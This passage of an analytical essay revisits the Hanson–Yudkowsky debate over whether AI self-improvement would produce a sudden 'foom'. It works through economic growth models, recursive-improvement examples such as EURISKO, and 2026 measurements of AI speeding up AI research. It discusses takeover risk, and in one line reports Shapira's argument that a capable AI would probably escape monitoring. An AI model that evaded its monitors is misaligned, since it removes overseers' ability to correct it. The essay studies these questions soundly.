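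Hanson's rule is a sensible guard against ad hoc theories, and Yudkowsky had offered little data of his own. But economists tested their models on workers who all think at about the same speed, so applying those models to AI also requires assumptions that nobody has tested on similar cases.

### Feedback loops that do not explode

In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", also published on 4 December, Hanson imagined a startup defending an absurd sales forecast. Its founders have studied many models of demand, and almost all predict either very slow or very fast growth. They argue that investors would lose a million dollars if growth is slow and make billions if it is fast, so even a 0.1 percent chance of fast growth makes the company a good bet. The flaw is that very few million-dollar investments return billions. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's choice between a stall and an explosion had the same flaw,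 because the share of imaginable models that predict an explosion is not the probability of one.

He added that economies are full of loops in which one kind of growth helps another. For example, larger populations contain more inventors, and cheaper transport lets industries serve bigger markets. Yet long stretches of accelerating growth are rare.

Yudkowsky replied that most AIs would not take off either, but that some hockey-stick forecasts come true, as with Microsoft and Google. He attributed much of what slows human economies to bad incentives, bureaucracy and regulation, which a single mind would not have. Hanson argued that a more basic cause is that people take the easiest gains first, and that an AI would do the same.

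When Hanson asked for a precise definition of recursion, Yudkowsky described a new loop in which the final output of a chain of optimizers feeds back into the design of an optimizer near the start. Hanson replied that his own examples qualified. Better transport, for instance, allows a more specialized economy, including specialized makers of transport, who then improve transport further. This seems to meet Yudkowsky's definition as worded, but it doesn't change the brains of the people making the improvements. Yudkowsky still had to show that changing those brains would overcome the shortage of easy gains.

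### Whether thinking stayed constant

Tyler, who had objected to Yudkowsky's account of brain evolution, also rejected the second precedent. He argued in the comments on Overcoming Bias that people think with the help of culture and machinery, so one should treat a person and their tools as a single system, which has been improving itself for a long time. Another commenter noted that brains also rewire themselves, for instance when blind people learn braille. Yudkowsky replied that he used "constant brains" to mean brains whose method of adapting stays constant, even though their connections change.

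Archaeology gives that definition some support. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson quotes a report that many archaeologists now attribute apparent revolutions in prehistoric behavior to gaps in the record or changing conditions rather than sudden advances in cognition. Hunters in South Africa, for example, made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had believed. Hanson cites this as evidence that growth was smooth within the foraging era, but it also suggests that people had the necessary abilities long before they fully used them.

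In an experiment on cumulative culture, *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology*, Derex and colleagues (2019) asked people to adjust the weights on a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster. Each person had five tries and passed the last two results to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chain, but people's understanding of why did not improve. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that technology can advance while brains stay the same. It also suggests that some historical progress came from copying and trying small changes, so the historical record is not a clean measure of what intelligence alone achieves.

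The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She argues that children acquire imitation, language and the ability to read other minds largely through culture, much as they learn to read. If she is right, culture has already rebuilt part of the cognitive level, and less of that level is protected from change than Yudkowsky supposed. Her view is contested, and even on her account culture works through learning abilities that people inherit.

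Tyler's own position allows for a large change, because he expected the loop to run "at more like full speed" once humans dropped out of it. In saying so, he conceded that human brains have been slowing the combined system down, which is close to Yudkowsky's reason for expecting AI to break the trend.

### More people, harder ideas

Constant brains do not imply constant effort, because the number of brains rose from a few million to billions. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model around this. Each person has some chance of inventing something that everyone can use, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. Better technology feeds more people, and population rises until living standards return to subsistence. With N for population and c for a constant, this gives

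dN/dt = cN²

Kremer found that each doubling of the population doubled its growth rate for most of the record since one million B.C., until growth slowed in recent decades.

He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced further. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. Although the sample is only five regions, which also differed in climate and crops, the ranking matches the model's prediction.

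Kremer's account competes with Hanson's because it has growth accelerating continuously rather than in jumps. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, also found faster-than-exponential growth in population and output, with both reaching infinity around 2052. Such dates are unreliable. Hanson cites a 1960 paper in *Science* that put an infinite human population at Friday, 13 November 2026. His own best fit of this type reached infinite output in 2004, with an average error of 10 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for his growth modes. The ancient data may be too poor to decide between the two accounts. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had modeled the data doubted that elaborate mathematics gave more insight than verbal debate.

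The acceleration ended when richer people stopped having more children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that population growth reliably falls at high levels of development, but that machines able to replace human labor might remove this limit.

Meanwhile, each new idea has come to require more research. Goetz argued in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that knowledge accelerates its own growth only while it spreads into new fields. Within a single field, such as curing cancer, he said returns are logarithmic, and he expected the same for an AI that kept studying how to improve itself. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) later measured this effect by dividing the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers, adjusted for their wages. Since the 1930s, research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold, while the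 growth produced by each unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 41.

They estimate that research productivity falls roughly with the cube of the level of technology. Doubling the level of technology would then mean that each further percent of growth takes eight times as much research. That decline is less severe than Goetz's logarithm, but it still undercuts the claim that constant brains produced exponential progress, because in the modern economy such progress has required exponentially more researchers.

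Yudkowsky mentioned that larger populations may have played a role. But if they played the main role, history tells us more about what happens when the number of thinkers can grow than about how well existing knowledge helps people discover more. AI could restore the feedback between output and the number of thinkers by turning output into more researchers, even if no AI rewrote its own algorithms. This supports expecting a large speedup, but through the mechanism that Hanson proposed. An AI that only got smarter, without multiplying, would still have to improve fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

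### Hanson's later position

In "What Core Argument?", posted on Overcoming Bias late in the 2008 debate, Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required about 60 doublings of capability in roughly a week, or one every three hours. At the pace Hanson had extrapolated for the next growth mode, 60 doublings of the economy would take between one and a half and three years. World output and an AI's capability differ, but the comparison brings the two men's positions closer, since Yudkowsky's argument allowed for a foom of two years.

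In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), Hanson answered Yudkowsky's complaint that he had picked one favorite analogy and refused to leave it. He called the past jumps a "useful if weak" guide, arguing that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over a few million years, but overall growth had sped up greatly and stayed fast only three times. He accepted that an AI's ability to redesign its mind would be a new factor, but thought one more factor was unlikely to cause a foom unless economists had reason to think it unusually powerful. He also noted that each jump had spread its gains more equally than the one before, which counts against a single winner.

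Ten years later, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an interview with the commentator Richard Hanania, Hanson put the risk of a fast AI takeoff ending the world at below 1 percent. He said that corporations are already superintelligences of a sort and that they improve themselves without taking over the world. Investors also move money toward whatever can improve fastest, until the returns even out. Someone who predicts a foom has to explain why one system would suddenly find a far cheaper way to improve. The comparison with corporations has an obvious weakness, because a corporation's thinking still depends on human employees.

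In a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Hanson said that human-level AI might be a century away, judging by how slowly machines were taking over jobs, and that changes in employment would give people time to react. He still expected the economy's doubling time to eventually fall to around two months. He also put more weight on culture than he had in 2008, arguing that humans outdid other apes mainly because they were better at copying one another.

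*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann et al., 2007) provides evidence for that last claim. Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and causes, but far better at learning from others. Shapira answered that culture passes ideas between brains, but a brain still has to understand each one. He added that spreading an innovation would be trivial for one large AI, since it would only have to send a message to another part of itself. If Hanson is right that growth depends mostly on how well innovations spread, his own theory gives a reason to expect faster growth inside such an AI.

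Hanson and Shapira also disagreed about how to calculate the risk. Hanson multiplied the chances of several assumptions. Seven assumptions at 50 percent each give a combined chance of about 0.8 percent, but only if they are independent. Shapira objected that they are not, since an AI capable enough to satisfy some of them would probably escape monitoring too.

Growth economists remain cautious even where they accept rapid progress in AI. Charles Jones's February 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, call AI probably the most transformative technology of our lifetimes. But he expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces such forecasts to "weak links", the steps in production that delay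 all the others. If AI makes nine of ten equally long steps instantaneous, the work takes a tenth of the time, and it gets no faster until the tenth step improves. In a paper with Christopher Tonetti, Jones estimates that AI will raise output by 4 percent by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

Weak links are a stronger objection to explosive growth in the whole economy than to a foom. An AI redesigning its own software does not have to wait for construction crews or clinical trials, though it may have to wait for chips and experiments.

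## Machines that help to improve machines

The designers that improved brains and economies could not rewrite themselves. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky predicted that if an AI could, its progress "should either flatline or FOOM" from a human point of view. Progress at a pace people could follow would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, within a narrow range he called the soft-takeoff keyhole. He conceded that the growth curves might all change just past known history in precisely the way that yields such a pace, but he plainly thought this would be an odd coincidence.

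He expected a young AI to flatline almost immediately without its programmers' help. In 2008, he added, even their help mostly achieved nothing.

### Two programs that stalled

A compiler translates a program into machine code, and an optimizing compiler also makes the result run faster. A programmer could write an optimizing compiler in the language it compiles and run it on itself. The new version would be faster but would produce the same output as the old one, so compiling it again would change nothing.

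Yudkowsky noticed an exception, a compiler that runs out of time before it has tried every optimization. A faster version gets further in the same time. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 percent faster, and each gain then brings another gain a fifth as large. The total rises to 24 percent, then 24.8, and approaches

0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25

In Yudkowsky's nuclear pile analogy, the multiplication factor is 0.2. Each improvement does lead to further improvement, but all the later cycles together add only five percentage points to the first gain.

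EURISKO is the more interesting failure. Douglas Lenat built it in the 1980s to apply heuristics, or rules of thumb, to problems that included circuit design and the war game Traveller. It became Traveller champion without having played a human before. Some of its heuristics proposed new heuristics and could revise themselves. For example, EURISKO started with a heuristic to investigate extreme cases and moved on to one to investigate cases close to the extremes. Lenat said that most of the conceptual work was finding a way to write heuristics that could modify themselves without usually breaking. Yudkowsky considered the program more recursive than humans or natural selection.

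EURISKO still stopped making progress, even though Lenat pruned its heuristics. Yudkowsky thought this was because EURISKO, like natural selection, lacked insight, and its changes to itself were either blind or the product of simple rules. A commenter complained that he had ignored Lenat's own theory, which had led Lenat to Cyc, a project to give a computer everyday knowledge piece by piece. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was a waste of Lenat's life.

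EURISKO is good evidence that giving a program access to its own rules isn't enough for takeoff. It is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's keyhole claim, that only a narrow range of diminishing returns would produce a soft takeoff, because anyone who thinks self-improvement is hard would also have expected EURISKO to stall. Yudkowsky attributed the stall to a lack of insight, but nobody could measure insight except by a program's results, so his diagnosis couldn't be used to predict which programs would have enough.

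Hanson had asked why Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had not taken over the world. Engelbart had planned a team that would build tools for building better tools. Yudkowsky replied that a computer might make such a team 10 percent better at building further tools, but people still had to do the rest of the work. If each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, he wrote, there might have been "a situation on our hands". Hanson thought 10 percent was far too low.

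### Chips that design chips

Tyler argued that Moore's law was already recursive, because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky proposed testing this by changing the engineers' computers and seeing how much their pace changed. He imagined giving Intel's engineers only machines from 1998, or machines from 2018 sealed so that the engineers could not copy the technology. He expected little change in either case, with the number of transistors on a chip perhaps doubling every 17 or 19 months instead of every 18.

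A former Intel engineer disagreed in the comments. He thought progress rose almost in proportion to computing power, because engineers have to simulate their designs before they manufacture them. He guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, they could finish each round of design hundreds of times faster. He did not assume that manufacturing, which limits how many transistors fit on a chip, would improve faster too, because it depends on physical experiments. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he hadn't known how heavily Intel relied on physics simulations.

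The correction weakens the keyhole argument more than either of them said. Rounds of design had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, so faster computers had roughly kept up with harder design problems. This was a strong feedback loop that neither stalled nor exploded. Yudkowsky could answer that human engineers were still doing the thinking, and that the industry had hired many more of them.

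He removed the human limit in a second thought experiment, in which the researchers are software running on the chips that they design. He called this not "the tiniest bit realistic", and less interesting than smarter minds, because it only makes minds faster. Suppose each doubling of chip speed takes 18 months of the researchers' own time. After the first doubling they live through 18 months in 9 months of outside time, then in 4.5, and so on:

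18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

If speed rises continuously instead of in jumps, the limit comes sooner. If y is the number of months the researchers have experienced after t calendar months, then dy/dt = 2^(y/18), and y goes to infinity as t approaches 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

Physical limits would end the process before then, but temporary obstacles would not slow it to a human pace. If researchers running at 64 times human speed made no progress on chips for ten years of their own time, less than two months would pass in the outside world. The result depends on robots and factories speeding up along with the researchers. If a new generation of chips always took at least three months to make, every doubling from the fourth onward would take three months, and growth would settle into a very fast exponential.

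### How narrow the keyhole is

The growth equation dA/dt = kA^r can be used to check the claim. In the table, k is 1, ability A starts at 1, and the returns exponent r varies.

| r | A at time 5 | A at time 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 1.5 | infinite since time 2 | infinite since time 2 |

Small changes in r near 1 have enormous effects, as Yudkowsky expected, but growth does not stall when r is below 1. At r = 0.5, the first doubling takes 0.8 units of time and the doubling after A reaches 36 takes about 5, so growth slows in percentage terms but continues. For growth to stop, returns must diminish more severely than under a power law, as they do when a compiler has a fixed stock of possible gains. In this model, a wide range of diminishing returns therefore produces growth that neither stalls nor explodes.

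Yudkowsky replied that such growth would still not happen on a human timescale. The equation doesn't specify a unit of time. If one unit is a day, an AI with r = 0.5 becomes 36 times as capable in ten days. If one unit is a century, the same growth takes a thousand years. He compared the keyhole to livable temperatures, which seem normal to people but are rare in a universe that is mostly far colder or far hotter. A commenter objected that someone who can't calculate the path of a takeoff can't call one outcome unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that astronomers can estimate the size of the region an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth without knowing the asteroid's exact path.

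This is a reasonable defense, but it changes the argument. The claim that feedback magnifies small differences is about the shape of the curve, while the defense is about the unit of time and assumes that this unit could be almost anything. As long as people still build the AI and its chips, pay for its experiments and decide when to train the next version, there is an ordinary reason for the pace to be somewhere near a human one.

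The table's infinities also depend on treating improvement as continuous. If improvement comes in separate cycles, the infinities disappear unless the generation time, the length of each cycle, shrinks toward zero. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives an example of growth that is faster than exponential but always finite. If an AI's ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the pattern continued, it would multiply about 310-fold in a year.

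Ord doubts that developers can shorten the cycles indefinitely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and better pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. He thinks a plausible explosion would begin with exponential growth at the pace of human research and speed up as AI shortened the cycle. Once the cycle stopped getting shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much higher rate, and eventually level off. Whether people would experience this as a foom depends mainly on how short the cycle can get, which r does not determine.

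### AI systems doing AI research

Ord also describes a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues that connects r to things economists can measure. It starts from a standard equation for research,

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labor and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do research as well as people and run on a fixed stock of computing power C, then L = C·A, because software that is twice as efficient supports twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this gives

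r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. For example, with λ at 0.6, a β of 0.4 gives r = 1.2 and a β of 0.8 gives r = 0.8. For the economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen roughly with the cube of the level of technology, which corresponds to a β of about 3. Even with λ at its maximum of 1, r would be −1 and growth would be slower than linear. An explosion in software would therefore require ideas there to run out far more slowly than in the rest of the economy.

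Experiments could also hold r down, because AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas and the model assumes a fixed amount of it. If they spend most of their time waiting for experiments, extra researchers contribute almost nothing, so λ falls toward zero and r falls toward 1 − β, which is below 1. But the model includes only cheaper AI labor, not gains in intelligence, so Ord regards it as something of a lower bound.

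The most direct measurement so far comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own combined benchmark index, the ratio was 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

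Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the attribution to AI.

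Other figures suggest how much of the benefit is lost between writing code and improving AI models. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and the new code is as useful as the old, a common economic model implies about 2.8 (8^0.5) times as much research. Progress in the AI models roughly doubled, though over a somewhat different period. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, gives the likely reasons: AI assistance supplies no extra chips or data, researchers find the easiest ideas first, and all experiments share the same limited computing power. Linch concludes that AI must be speeding up the research work by far more than a factor of two.

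OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes its own work similarly. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set priorities and judge results, and that overall progress will probably lag behind the growth in code and experiments. The agents' abilities are also uneven. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported OpenAI figures showing that agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference (running trained models).

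A doubled pace doesn't settle the value of r. If Anthropic's pace stayed at twice the old one, the company would make two years of progress every year. If the pace instead doubled again after every two years' worth of progress at the old rate, those stretches would take one year, then six months, then three, with a limit two years away, as with the researchers on their own chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that year, but a single change of pace could be either a one-time gain or the start of a compounding one. Ord makes the point more generally: growth measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

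### The loop with people in it

Yudkowsky expected programmers to push an AI up to a threshold, after which it would improve itself. Instead, AI has been gradually taking over the work of AI research. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50 percent and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. The steps that people still do therefore keep progress on a human timescale until AI does nearly all of the work.

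The smooth acceleration at Anthropic is not a clean counterexample to "flatline or FOOM", because Yudkowsky's prediction was about an AI that improves itself, and people are still involved in this work. It does count against his account of the period before that point. He expected a weak AI's own contribution to fizzle out, but current systems contribute a great deal while still depending on people. Some of the limits on speed will also remain once people are no longer involved, since chips and training runs take time whoever plans them.

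Yudkowsky has acknowledged part of the mismatch. In September 2021, in comments to the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, he wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalized "much faster and earlier" in the 2010s than in the picture he had presented to Hanson. Deep learning trains large neural networks on data, and developers had made those networks far more capable by enlarging them, with little help from the networks themselves. Yudkowsky took this rapid progress as a warning that reality can be more extreme than the claims he is prepared to defend. He distinguished a "slide", in which a system becomes more capable as developers scale it up, from the "edge" beyond which an AI can carry itself to superintelligence. He was sure only that a mind well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would be past the edge, and thought a less capable AI might be too.

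Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky that month, thought recursive self-improvement was a powerful abstraction that becomes much messier in the real world. He argued that Yudkowsky had neglected this messiness and so predicted a jump from very little self-improvement to a great deal, with little time in between for people to learn and prepare. In Ngo's summary of the reply, Yudkowsky agreed that deep learning had produced powerful abilities without recursion, but said he had never claimed that recursion was how AI would reach human-level generality.

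That reply defends the claim about what happens beyond the edge, but it is a weaker defense for the period before the edge, where Ngo's criticism has held up well. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that programmers would get no benefit from recursion while they were pushing an AI along. If METR is right, Anthropic's researchers have been getting that benefit for much of 2026.
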